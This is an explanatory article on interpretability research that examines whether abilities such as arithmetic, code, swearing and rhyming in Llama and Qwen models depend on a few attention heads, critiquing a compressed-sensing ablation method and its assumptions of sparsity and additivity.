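# Are transformer capabilities localised in a few attention heads? The evidence, and the limits of adding up head effects

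## Attention heads, ablation, and the two claims at issue

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer has multiple attention heads that work in parallel to move information from one token position to another. Researchers who study localisation ask whether an ability of a model, such as arithmetic or writing code, depends on a few identifiable parts. Their standard experiment is ablation, in which they switch some parts off and measure what the model can no longer do.

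Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* that switching off five of a model's thousand or so heads can remove much of its arithmetic ability and leave other abilities nearly intact. Their fast method for finding such heads assumes sparsity and additivity. Sparsity means that only a few heads matter much to a given ability. Additivity means that the damage from removing several heads is about the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Either assumption can hold without the other, so each needs its own evidence.

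### How a transformer layer works

A transformer first turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running total that the model keeps at each token position. In each layer, the attention heads read the stream and each adds a vector to it. Then a feedforward network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reads the result at each position separately and adds another vector. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a matrix to get logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

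Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of a single head at position *i* as a weighted sum:

output at *i* = Σ *a*(*i*, *j*) · *x*(*j*) · *W*, over all positions *j* up to and including *i*

Here *x*(*j*) is the residual stream at position *j*, and *a*(*i*, *j*) is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes from *i* to *j*. The head computes a query vector from position *i* and a key vector from each position it can read, takes the dot product of the query with every key, and applies softmax to get weights that add up to one. The matrix *W*, which training fixes, determines what the head takes from those positions and what it writes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stressed that where a head moves information from is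 separable from what it moves.

Since everything enters the stream by addition, the logits are a sum of contributions from every head, every MLP and the original token, apart from a rescaling step just before the end. Elhage and colleagues therefore call heads "independent and additive", which describes how heads write to the stream. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the heads' effects on behaviour need not add, because later layers respond to the stream non-linearly.

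GPT-2 small, an old and widely studied model, has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, and Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers of 40, or 1,920. The label L15H13 means head 13 in layer 15, counting from zero.

### Ablation and activation patching

An ablation has to put something in place of the output it removes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". Suppose, with invented numbers, that one head writes a single value that pushes the model towards "Rome" and away from "Paris". The value is 5 on this prompt, −3 on "The Louvre is in", and 2 on average over a large set of prompts. Zero ablation replaces the 5 with 0. Mean ablation replaces it with 2. Resample ablation replaces it with −3, the value from "The Louvre is in".

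Zero ablation and mean ablation test different things. Suppose later layers rely on a push of about 2 for every prompt. Zero ablation removes that constant as well as the information about the Colosseum, so the model may fail for a reason unrelated to Rome. Mean ablation keeps the constant and removes only what is specific to the prompt. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used mean ablation for this reason, and because zero ablation gave noisy results in practice.

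An average, however, may be a value that no real input produces. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument by Chan and colleagues that zeros and means both take the model too far from activations it could actually have, which favours resampling. Zero ablation is still common. Bair and colleagues use it, as does *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads in reasoning models in which mean ablation often failed to tell groups of heads apart. That paper treats a large drop in performance under zero ablation only as evidence that the model needs the head's complete output.

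Activation patching, the general operation behind resampling, means saving an activation from one run of the model and writing it into another. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions, which can give different results for the same head. Noising puts the Louvre value into the Colosseum run to see whether "Rome" disappears, which tests whether the original value was necessary for that answer. Denoising puts the Colosseum value into the Louvre run to see whether "Rome" appears, which tests whether that value is enough to restore the answer.

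Ablation is also easy to code incorrectly. Software usually joins the outputs of a layer's heads and passes them together through one matrix, the output projection, which mixes them. Zeroing a slice of the result after that step removes a bit of many heads' output instead of all of one head's. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared this mistake with correct ablation on a simple copying task. The two sets of head scores were essentially uncorrelated (*r* = 0.057), and their top five heads did not overlap.

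### Capability, necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Here, a capability is an ability measured by accuracy on a set of tasks, such as the share of arithmetic word problems a model gets right. Bair and colleagues exclude behaviour that relies only on recalled facts or memorised text. They measure a head's importance as the intact model's accuracy minus its accuracy without that head. The difference is negative when removing the head improves accuracy, and *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) searches for small sets of heads, typically three, whose removal has this effect on a task.

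A set of heads is necessary for a capability if removing the set destroys the capability. It is sufficient if the capability survives when all other heads are ablated. It is specific if removing it leaves other capabilities intact. None of these properties implies another. For example, a head that keeps all of a model's text coherent is necessary for arithmetic but not specific to it. Bair and colleagues describe their arithmetic heads as "necessary, but not sufficient", because the model performed poorly when it kept the task-specific heads but lost most of the others. "Localised" in this sense means that the capability depends on a few heads, which leaves open how much of the computation happens in the rest of the model.

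Accuracy is a coarse measure of a head's effect because each answer counts only as right or wrong. A head that weakens the correct answer without changing the model's output appears to have no effect, while a head that adds the last small amount needed to make the answer correct may get all the credit. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore prefer the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, for exploratory work. They accept accuracy for confirming a finding, since whether the model answers correctly is often what matters in the end.

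### Sparse or additive: four invented heads

Bair and colleagues assume additivity only for the few heads that matter for the task, and treat any interactions among heads as noise. A toy example shows how much this assumption differs from sparsity. In it, a model with heads A, B, C and D answers 80% of arithmetic questions correctly when intact and 20% with all four heads ablated. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost under three possible wirings.

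| Heads ablated | Redundant pair | Serial pair | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 60 | 15 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| A and B | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All four | 60 | 60 | 60 |

In the redundant wiring, either A or B can do the whole job alone. In the serial wiring, B uses A's output, so the model needs both. Only A and B matter in either wiring, and if the model also had 996 idle heads, the capability would be very sparse, depending on two heads in a thousand. Removing A and B together causes a loss of 60 points in both wirings, but adding up the single-head losses predicts 0 for the redundant wiring and 120 for the serial one. The interaction, meaning the joint loss minus the sum of the single losses, is therefore +60 for the redundant pair and −60 for the serial pair.

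The even spread is the reverse case, in which the heads' individual effects add up exactly to their combined effect, but no head matters more than any other. If the same 60 points were spread over a thousand heads, each would account for 0.06 of a point, far too little to see in a test of a hundred questions.

Sparsity and additivity can coincide. If ablating head A lowered the score by 40 points, ablating B lowered it by 20 and ablating both lowered it by 60, a search that ablated one head at a time would find every important head. The same search on the redundant wiring would find none, and a careless reader would conclude that arithmetic was spread across the model. Heimersheim and Nanda make a similar point about patching, using logic gates. When either of two components is enough (an OR gate), noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising one restores the answer. When the model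 needs both (an AND gate), noising one breaks the answer, while denoising one does not restore it.

### The pruning studies of 2019

Head ablation goes back to Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*. They zeroed heads one at a time in a translation model and found that only 8 of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence, made a statistically significant difference. For half of those eight, removing the head improved the translations. When they removed heads cumulatively, starting with the least important, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads, and 40% of those in the language model BERT, before performance fell sharply. Most heads were thus dispensable individually but not together, which fits redundancy, though many small losses adding up would look much the same. Voita, Talbot and colleagues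 (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed 38 of 48 encoder heads from an English–Russian model and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard score for translation quality. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word, were the last to be pruned. But they kept training the encoder as they pruned it, so the surviving heads could adapt, which the heads of a frozen model cannot do. Later work tested harder tasks and much larger models. Bair and colleagues tested mathematics and code in models of up to 14 billion parameters, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated individual neurons in a model of 32 billion.

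### The IOI task and its heads

The best-mapped example of heads working together comes from a small model and a narrow task. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model reads a sentence missing its last word, such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", and must supply "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference between the two names in GPT-2 small. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. It could do so and still rank another token first, and the average probability it gave the right name was 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which uses the task as a test bed, put the model's accuracy at 79.7%.

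Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour back from the output and proposed a circuit, a set of components and connections, as its mechanism. The circuit contains 26 heads in seven roles, which the table lists roughly in the order information flows.

| Role | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
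| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | At the end of the prompt, read that signal and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject |
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
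| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Attend to names in the same way but lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly matter for copying the name when the name movers are missing |

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated, so the 26 heads come close to being sufficient. They still need the MLPs, because the model could not do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer were ablated. Wang and colleagues put the circuit at 1.1% of the model, counting each head separately at each token position, but it includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

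Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any heads that copy the name. They ablated all three name movers at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched again with the name movers still ablated and found the heads that had taken over. They did not know why the other heads compensate, but guessed that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favours models that can work without any one part.

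## How important heads are estimated from random ablations

The obvious way to find the heads behind a capability is to ablate them one at a time. In Llama 3.1 8B that takes 1,024 evaluations, each a run of the model over a set of test questions. Bair and colleagues use this one-shot search as a baseline and keep the five heads whose removal lowers accuracy the most. They also run a greedy search, which removes the head whose loss lowers accuracy the most, tests the remaining heads with that one gone, and repeats until it has removed five. That takes about 5,120 evaluations. The better version of their own method takes 100 or 200. It uses ideas from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from far fewer measurements than the signal has entries.

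### From masks to scores

The method ablates random groups of heads and then works out which members of the groups did the damage:

1. Build a mask matrix Φ with a row for each evaluation and a column for each head. An entry is 1 if that evaluation ablates that head and 0 if it leaves the head alone.
2. For every row, zero the outputs of the marked heads and record the model's accuracy, usually on 100 questions.
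3. Fit the equation *y* = β0 + Φ*x* + ε. Here *y* lists the accuracies, β0 is the accuracy with no head ablated, *x* holds one coefficient per head for the change in accuracy when that head goes missing, and ε is the part of *y* that the sum leaves unexplained.
4. Take the five heads with the most negative coefficients, after setting aside the few whose removal damages every task.

With 100 masks, step 3 has 100 equations and 1,024 unknowns, so infinitely many versions of *x* fit the data. Bair and colleagues choose among them with the Lasso, a form of regression that minimises

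(1/2*M*) · ‖*y* − β0 − Φ*x*‖² + λ · Σ|*x*(*j*)|

where *M* is the number of masks. The first term measures misfit. The second is a penalty that grows with the total effect assigned to heads. Suppose L15H13 is off in masks 3 and 47 only, and accuracy in both is 30 points below normal. A coefficient of −30 for L15H13 explains both masks at a penalty of 30λ. Blaming a different head in each mask costs 60λ, and it also fits badly wherever those two heads were off and accuracy was normal. The minimum therefore puts the blame on L15H13.

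The Lasso penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. With 100 masks, the Lasso gives at most about 100 non-zero coefficients however many heads matter, so a short list of heads is not evidence that few heads matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who reused the method on another model in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, also treat the additive fit as "a ranking heuristic" and say that a sparse fit alone does not establish how many heads are relevant to the task. Showing that few heads matter requires ablating the listed heads afterwards.

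Bair and colleagues build Φ in two ways. Bernoulli masks ablate each head independently with a fixed probability, as is standard in compressed sensing. Stratified masks add the constraint that every head is ablated about the same number of times, which matters when there are few masks. If each of 100 Bernoulli masks ablates 2% of heads, a given head has a 13% chance (0.98^100) of never being ablated, which would leave the regression with no data on it. The chance of this happening to at least one of five important heads is about one in two. Across the four capabilities tested (mathematics, code, swearing and rhyming), ablating the heads found with stratified masks did at least as much damage as ablating those found with Bernoulli masks. The stratified version needed half as many masks for mathematics and swearing, and the same number for code and rhyming.

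### The two premises

The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only *k* of the *N* heads matter much, which allows 100 masks to replace 1,024 separate tests. It also assumes additivity, so that a regression can divide a group's loss among its members. Bair and colleagues expect additivity to hold for the few heads that matter when performance is close to the intact model's, where they assume first-order effects outweigh interactions. Any remaining interactions go into ε.

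### Why so few masks could be enough

If only one of eight heads matters, three ablation masks can find it, compared with eight if each mask ablates a single head. The heads are numbered 0 to 7 in binary. The first mask ablates the heads whose first digit is 1 (4, 5, 6 and 7), the second those whose middle digit is 1 (2, 3, 6 and 7), and the third those whose last digit is 1 (1, 3, 5 and 7). If head 5 is the one that matters, accuracy falls under the first and third masks but not the second, which gives 101, the binary for 5. Each doubling of the number of heads adds only one mask, so ten masks would find a single important head among 1,024.

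If more heads are important, there are more possible sets to distinguish, but the number of masks needed still grows slowly. There are about 9 trillion ways to choose 5 heads from 1,024, or roughly 2^43, so identifying one set takes at least 43 yes-or-no answers. In general, the logarithm of the number of sets grows roughly as *k* log(*N*/*k*), and compressed sensing can recover a sparse *x* from a number of measurements of the order of *k* log(*N*/*k*). For *k* = 5 and *N* = 1,024, *k* ln(*N*/*k*) is about 27. This is only a rough scale because the formula leaves out a constant factor, so 27 measurements may not be enough.

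In *Sharp thresholds for high-dimensional and noisy recovery of sparsity*, Wainwright worked out how many noisy measurements the Lasso itself needs. For matrices with entries drawn at random from a normal distribution, the threshold is about 2*k* ln(*N* − *k*), in the form given by Omidiran and Wainwright (2008) in *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise*. In large problems, the Lasso almost always finds the exact set with more measurements than this and almost always fails with fewer. Here the threshold would be 69, and 100 masks would exceed it, but a mask matrix is mostly zeros, which makes it very different from a matrix of normal draws.

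*Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* (Candes, Romberg and Tao, 2005) requires every small set of columns to be nearly perpendicular, a condition called restricted isometry. This prevents one small group of heads from producing the same pattern of losses as another. Random matrices of +1 and −1, which are equivalent to masks with half the heads off, satisfy the condition with overwhelming probability if *x* is sparse enough, but masks with 2% of the heads off do not. If two heads are each off in two masks and share one of them, their columns have a correlation of 0.49. All the heads turned off in any one mask overlap in this way, which is enough to violate the condition even when only one head matters.

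Recovery can succeed even when this condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing* (Candès and Plan, 2010) proves, without this condition, that on the order of μ · *k* · log *N* measurements are enough. The coherence μ is the largest squared entry of the matrix after rescaling each column to mean 0 and variance 1. It is 1 for masks that ablate half the heads, 0.98/0.02 = 49 for masks that ablate 2%, and about *N*, the worst case, for testing one head at a time. By this formula, masks that ablate 2% of heads could require 49 times as many evaluations as masks that ablate half. The actual increase may be smaller. *Information-theoretic limits on sparse signal recovery* (Wang, Wainwright and Ramchandran, 2008) shows that filling a matrix mostly with zeros can have no effect, a minor effect or a dramatic effect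 on the number of measurements needed, depending on how sparse the signal and the matrix are. It also shows that the smallest effect one hopes to detect is key to how many measurements are needed, since an important head with a tiny effect can be arbitrarily hard to find.

The guarantees also depend on the noise. The guarantee from Candès and colleagues covers any measurement error of bounded size, including error that depends on the mask, but it only limits the error in the estimate of *x* to at most a constant times the size of the measurement error. For a well-behaved matrix the constant is about nine. Candès and Plan obtain sharper bounds by assuming random noise, or at least error that does not line up with any column of the matrix. Interactions between heads violate this assumption because they do line up with columns. If heads A and B are redundant, the extra loss appears in exactly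 those masks where both are off. Running the same mask again reproduces that loss, so it does not average out as independent noise would.

Bair and colleagues write that the theory "informally motivates" their approach, but they do not claim that the theorems apply. They justify the linear approximation by its results, since the heads it finds turn out to matter. These results are good evidence about those heads but weaker evidence for additivity, because a linear fit can pick out a head with a very large effect even when heads interact strongly.

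### What 100 masks cover

Bair and colleagues searched for the arithmetic heads of Llama 3.1 8B using GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They settled on 100 masks, each of which turns off 2% of the heads, or about 20. Each head is off in about two masks. If five heads matter, about 90 of the 100 masks leave all five on. A given pair of heads is off together in 100 × 0.02² = 0.04 masks on average, so there is a 96% chance that no mask turns off both. If arithmetic depended on a redundant pair, this design would nearly always miss it.

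Two masks per head provide little data, even if heads don't interact. Omidiran and Wainwright proved that no method is guaranteed to recover the right heads and the signs of their effects if the number of masks per head stays bounded as the problem grows and the smallest effect does not grow. Even someone who knew the effects of all the other heads would have to judge each head from a couple of noisy measurements.

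A control experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. When Bair and colleagues ablated five random heads, accuracy on GSM8K fell by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8. If effects add, the standard deviation is about 12 points for 20 heads, and about 8 for the average of two masks. Among a thousand heads with no effect, the one that looked most important would then appear to lower accuracy by around 25 points when ablated. The Lasso should do better than simple averages, because it can account for the strongest heads before scoring the rest. But it cannot separate two heads that are ablated in exactly the same masks, and if the masks are otherwise random, about one head in five shares all its masks with another head.

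The heads that each search returned for GSM8K agree only in part:

| Search | Evaluations | Top five heads |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 5,120 | L16H21, L15H13, L18H18, L18H31, L0H28 |
| One-shot | 1,024 | L16H21, L15H13, L13H18, L1H30, L0H28 |
| Bernoulli masks | 200 | L15H13, L16H21, L13H18, L30H3, L9H19 |
| Stratified masks | 100 | L15H13, L16H2, L12H12, L16H21, L13H18 |

All four lists include L15H13 and L16H21. The stratified list also has L16H2 and L12H12, which no other search returned. For code, swearing and rhyming, only one head per capability appears in all four lists. Bair and colleagues repeated the stratified search with three random seeds and scored the results against the one-shot ranking. With 100 masks, the search recovered half of the top two heads on average and a third of the top five. With 300 masks, it recovered two thirds of the top two and just over half of the top five.

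They say the figures are low because only two heads matter much for arithmetic, so the lower places are mostly noise. That seems right for the lower places, but it explains less well why the search so often failed to rank both important heads in the top two. A head that misses the top two can still make the list of five, though, as L16H21 did here.

### The smallest effect the penalty lets through

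Bair and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in a standard software package. The objective given above is the one documented for scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Lasso*. Under this objective, if a head's column is uncorrelated with the others, the Lasso moves its ordinary least-squares estimate towards zero by λ/(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of masks in which the head is off, and sets any estimate smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.01 and *p* = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.01/0.0196, or 0.51 in the units of *y*.

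The cutoff is about half a percentage point if accuracy is measured from 0 to 100, and 51 percentage points if it is measured from 0 to 1. Only the 0 to 100 scale fits the results, because removing the top-ranked arithmetic head alone lowers accuracy by 28 points, and a cutoff of 51 would have excluded it. The settings Chen and colleagues used are consistent with this, since they recorded accuracy as a fraction and set λ to 0.0001, which is the same penalty as 0.01 on percentages.

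On that reading, the penalty screens out very little. There are many more heads than masks, so the fit can explain much of the random variation between masks by assigning small effects to heads that do nothing. The cutoff at five heads therefore mostly determines which heads are selected. Chen and colleagues also note that lower in the ranking, many coefficients are zero or close to it, so the tie-breaking method affects which heads the procedure keeps.

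Their experiment suggests that the ranking is informative. They fitted the scores to Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 heads, using 200 masks with 5% of heads off, so each head was off in about ten masks. One copy of the model then passed its stored attention keys and values to a second copy, which could also read the question. When they kept only 50 of the 288 groups of keys and values, choosing groups by the scores gave 87.6% on GSM8K, against 60.5% for choosing at random. When they kept only ten groups, the two methods did equally well. The test is indirect, since removing stored keys and values differs from ablating a head.

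### Choosing the ablation rate

The share of heads to ablate in each mask is a compromise. The table shows the effects of several rates for 100 masks on Llama 3.1 8B. The last column concerns L1H29 and L1H31, two heads in the second layer. Ablating either one alone lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to about 1%.

| Heads off | Heads per mask | Masks per head | Masks per pair | Coherence μ | Masks with L1H29 or L1H31 off |
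|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.01 | 99 | 2 |
| 2% | 20 | 2 | 0.04 | 49 | 4 |
| 5% | 51 | 5 | 0.25 | 19 | 10 |
| 10% | 102 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 19 |
| 50% | 512 | 50 | 25 | 1 | 75 |

A higher rate gives more measurements of every head and every pair, and brings the matrix closer to those for which the theorems work best, but it also destroys the model's accuracy. At 50%, three masks in four remove L1H29, L1H31 or both, and the rest remove hundreds of other heads. Once accuracy is near zero, removing an arithmetic head can hardly lower it further, so the mask provides almost no information about that head.

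Interactions become a problem well before that. A mask of 20 heads contains 190 pairs that could interact, and a mask of 51 contains 1,275. Bair and colleagues assume that head effects add up when performance is close to the intact model's, and higher ablation rates move the model further from that level.

The ablation rate also affects what a coefficient means. At 2%, a head's coefficient estimates the average loss from ablating it when about 20 other random heads are also ablated, which may differ from the loss in an otherwise intact model. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) describes COAR, an earlier method that also fits a linear regression to random ablations, but for a model's output on one example at a time. COAR also requires choosing what share to ablate. Ablation pushes activations away from their normal range, but according to the paper this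 is acceptable because the aim is to predict the resulting change in output.

Bair and colleagues chose the rate and the number of masks by trial. They ran the method at each setting, ablated the heads it returned, and kept the setting where this hurt performance most on the same 100 questions. The best setting varied by task. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 100 masks at 2% for GSM8K, 200 at 1% for code and 100 at 5% for rhyming.

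The figure of 100 evaluations excludes those needed to choose the settings. They recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 masks at rates of 1%, 2% and 5%. Running these nine combinations separately takes 1,800 evaluations, more than the 1,024 of the one-shot search. Reusing the smaller sets of masks within the larger ones would reduce the total to 900. They report needing up to 50 times fewer evaluations than the greedy search, but this therefore applies only when the right settings are already known.

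## What ablating five heads did to Llama and Qwen models

Bair and colleagues ran the stratified search on six instruction-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, then ablated the five heads it found for each capability. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 percentage points from 78.5% in Llama 3.1 8B, and by 60.5 points from 82.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Both models lost only about 1 point on average across four general benchmarks: HellaSwag (completing everyday descriptions), BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), ARC Challenge (school science) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects).

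The table gives the points lost on each capability, averaged over three random seeds. The figures in brackets give each loss as a share of the intact model's score.

| Model | Maths | Code | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22.8 (69%) | 6.9 (21%) | 73.0 (73%) | 32.7 (79%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.8 (62%) | 10.4 (23%) | 36.0 (36%) | 20.1 (30%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 (52%) | 11.7 (20%) | 80.0 (80%) | 18.3 (28%) |
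| Qwen 2.5 3B | 31.7 (50%) | 49.0 (91%) | 21.8 (22%) | 17.4 (60%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.5 (73%) | 34.9 (93%) | 61.2 (61%) | 27.7 (71%) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.3 (51%) | 36.0 (100%) | 32.6 (33%) | 30.1 (53%) |

The code test is MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The swearing test has 12 prompts, such as a request for words to filter out of blog comments. Its score is the number of profanities the model produces, as a percentage of the intact model's number. A model that politely refused would therefore score as low as one that had lost the vocabulary. The rhyming test has 113 prompts.

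Without five of its heads, Llama 3.1 8B still solved 38% of the word problems, about half as many as before. This is a smaller drop than Bair and colleagues suggest in a summary for general readers, where they write that a model's maths performance "collapses" without its five heads.

### Controls

Ablating five random heads in Llama 3.1 8B lowered its score by only 6.0 points on GSM8K and 1.2 on MBPP. It also lowered scores on the general benchmarks by about 1 point, so on those tests the maths heads mattered no more than five random ones.

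Mean ablation of the maths heads in the same model lowered its GSM8K score by 36.3 points, compared with 40.6 for zero ablation. Most of the loss therefore comes from removing information that varies with the prompt, rather than a constant that later layers rely on. Bair and colleagues ran this check only for maths in one model.

Ablating the heads found with one dataset also lowered scores on other datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the GSM8K heads lowered the score on Arithmetic, a set of plain arithmetic problems, by 60.2 points, and ablating the Arithmetic heads lowered the GSM8K score by 37.2 points. Ablating the MBPP heads lowered the score on HumanEval, another set of programming problems, by 15.9 points.

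Accuracy falls a long way without these heads, so they are necessary to a degree. Removing them does not test whether they could do the task without the other heads, so these results cannot show that they are sufficient. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, nevertheless cites the work as showing that one to five heads "can suffice" for a capability.

### How specific the heads are

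An average over four general benchmarks can hide a large loss on one of them. In Qwen 2.5 7B, ablating the code heads lowered the average by 3.7 points, but the HellaSwag score fell by 9.1 points, from 80.4% to 71.3%. Ablating the rhyming heads had a similar effect.

The general benchmarks are also all multiple-choice, while GSM8K and MBPP require the model to write a long answer. Ablating a head that helps the model write long answers would lower scores on both maths word problems and code but not on the general benchmarks, so the head would look specific to whichever task the search used. Bair and colleagues' per-dataset results do not show how ablating the maths heads affects code, or how ablating the code heads affects maths. Those comparisons would help to rule this out.

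Arithmetic is a useful check on the maths heads because it is scored as multiple-choice. Ablating these heads greatly reduced Arithmetic accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. In the 3B model, ablating the GSM8K heads cut it from 68.3% to 14.7%. In Llama 3.2 1B, ablating the GSM8K heads removed more than two thirds of the model's accuracy on word problems but only lowered Arithmetic from 51.7% to 49.7%. None of the five heads found with GSM8K in that model were among the five found with Arithmetic. Its GSM8K heads probably do something other than arithmetic, such as reading the problem or setting out the steps.

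Quirke measured specificity more strictly, as the damage to the target task minus the largest damage to any other task. He zeroed heads in Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using 25 prompts for each of six tasks: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates, clock times, and facts as a control. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, he found five heads that were cleanly selective. In two others, the heads also noticeably damaged other tasks, and in the remaining three they were not selective.

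Selective heads can still have small effects. Quirke found that ablating the five arithmetic heads in Llama 3 8B lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.166, which makes that answer about 15% less probable. In Qwen, ablating the selected arithmetic heads turned 9% of arithmetic answers from right to wrong, but also 10% of answers on a control task.

The two measures also pick out different heads. L15H13 and L16H21, the main maths heads of Llama 3.1 8B, are missing from Quirke's arithmetic list for the closely related Llama 3 8B. L15H13 is on his list for dates and L16H21 on his list for clock times. Removing L15H13 hurt performance on another task almost as much as on dates, so it seems to matter for several tasks that involve numbers.

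### How stable the results are

Bair and colleagues report that removing only L15H13 and L16H21 lowers the GSM8K score by 35 points, which is most of the loss from removing five heads. The lower-ranked heads also matter. When the search used 200 masks instead of 100, the average loss from removing five heads rose from 40.6 to 44.1 points, and with 300 masks it rose to 52.4. If only those two heads mattered, better searches could not raise the loss much above 35 points.

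Individual runs also vary. Single runs with 100 masks, reported elsewhere in the paper, produced drops of 34.1 and 48.4 points. The swearing results vary most, with standard deviations of about 30 points across seeds in the two larger Qwen models.

For code in Llama 3.1 8B, the four searches found 16 different heads in total, and only L24H31 was on every list. Ablating the greedy, one-shot and stratified sets still reduced code performance by similar amounts (20.0, 17.0 and 16.0 points). L24H31 may account for most of this loss, or many heads may each contribute a little. Either way, the loss is small compared with the effect on maths, and code in the Llama models is at best weakly localised.

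Choosing the settings that do the most damage also exaggerates the damage measured on the questions used to choose them. Bair and colleagues limited this by evaluating the final heads on the full benchmarks. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 100 used in the search have little effect on the final score. The problem is greater for swearing and rhyming, where the final scores include the 6 of 12 swearing prompts and 50 of 113 rhyming prompts used in the search.

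*Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, which shares two authors with the original study, kept the two sets of questions apart. Removing the heads whose removal was meant to improve performance raised accuracy on new questions in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 1.3 and 13.1 points. The effects of removing a small group of heads can therefore carry over to new questions, but some of those effects are positive. An unchanged average on general benchmarks could thus be a mixture of gains and losses.

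### What the cumulative ablations say about additivity

In Llama 3.1 8B, Bair and colleagues also removed the five heads cumulatively. The table gives the total points lost at each stage of one run.

| Heads removed | Maths | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 | 81.8 | 18.6 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 75.0 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 90.1 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 95.3 | 37.2 |
| 5 | 48.4 | 85.4 | 34.5 |

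Removing the second to fifth maths heads lowers the score by 2.6, 3.1, 5.8 and 8.8 points in turn, so the losses grow, although the paper describes the returns as diminishing. Redundancy could cause this, if the later heads matter more once the earlier ones are gone. The search could also have ranked the heads in the wrong order. The totals can't distinguish these explanations, because a test of additivity needs the loss from removing each head alone, and the table gives that only for the first.

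Removing both of the main maths heads, L15H13 and L16H21, lowers the score by 35 points, which is probably less than the sum of their separate effects. L15H13 is first on the stratified list, so it is presumably the head whose removal alone lowers the score by 28.1 points. L16H21 is first on both the greedy and one-shot lists. If those lists are in order of damage, removing L16H21 alone lowers the score by about as much or more, and the two losses should add up to at least 56 points. The interaction of about −21 points suggests serial dependence, which would make sense for heads that, according to earlier work, attend to the first and second numbers in a sum. The one-shot ranking is noisy because it uses few questions, but the effects would be additive only if removing L16H21 alone lowered the score by just 7 points, and noise is unlikely to have ranked such a head above one with a 28-point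 effect.

In the swearing column, one head, L11H2, accounts for about 80% of the score, and all four searches found it. The column provides almost no evidence about whether head effects add up, because less than a fifth of the score remains after the first removal, and with 12 prompts the later rises and falls could be noise.

If head effects added exactly and there were no noise, greedy and one-shot searches would return the same heads, because removing one head would not change the ranking of the others. For rhyming, they agree on only two of five. Removing the greedy set lowers rhyming performance by 59.3 points, compared with 43.4 for the one-shot set and 34.5 for the stratified set. Such a gap would arise if some heads matter only after others are removed, though noise could explain part of it. The gap is smaller for maths, where removing the greedy, one-shot and stratified sets lowers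 performance by 55.4, 47.9 and 48.4 points.

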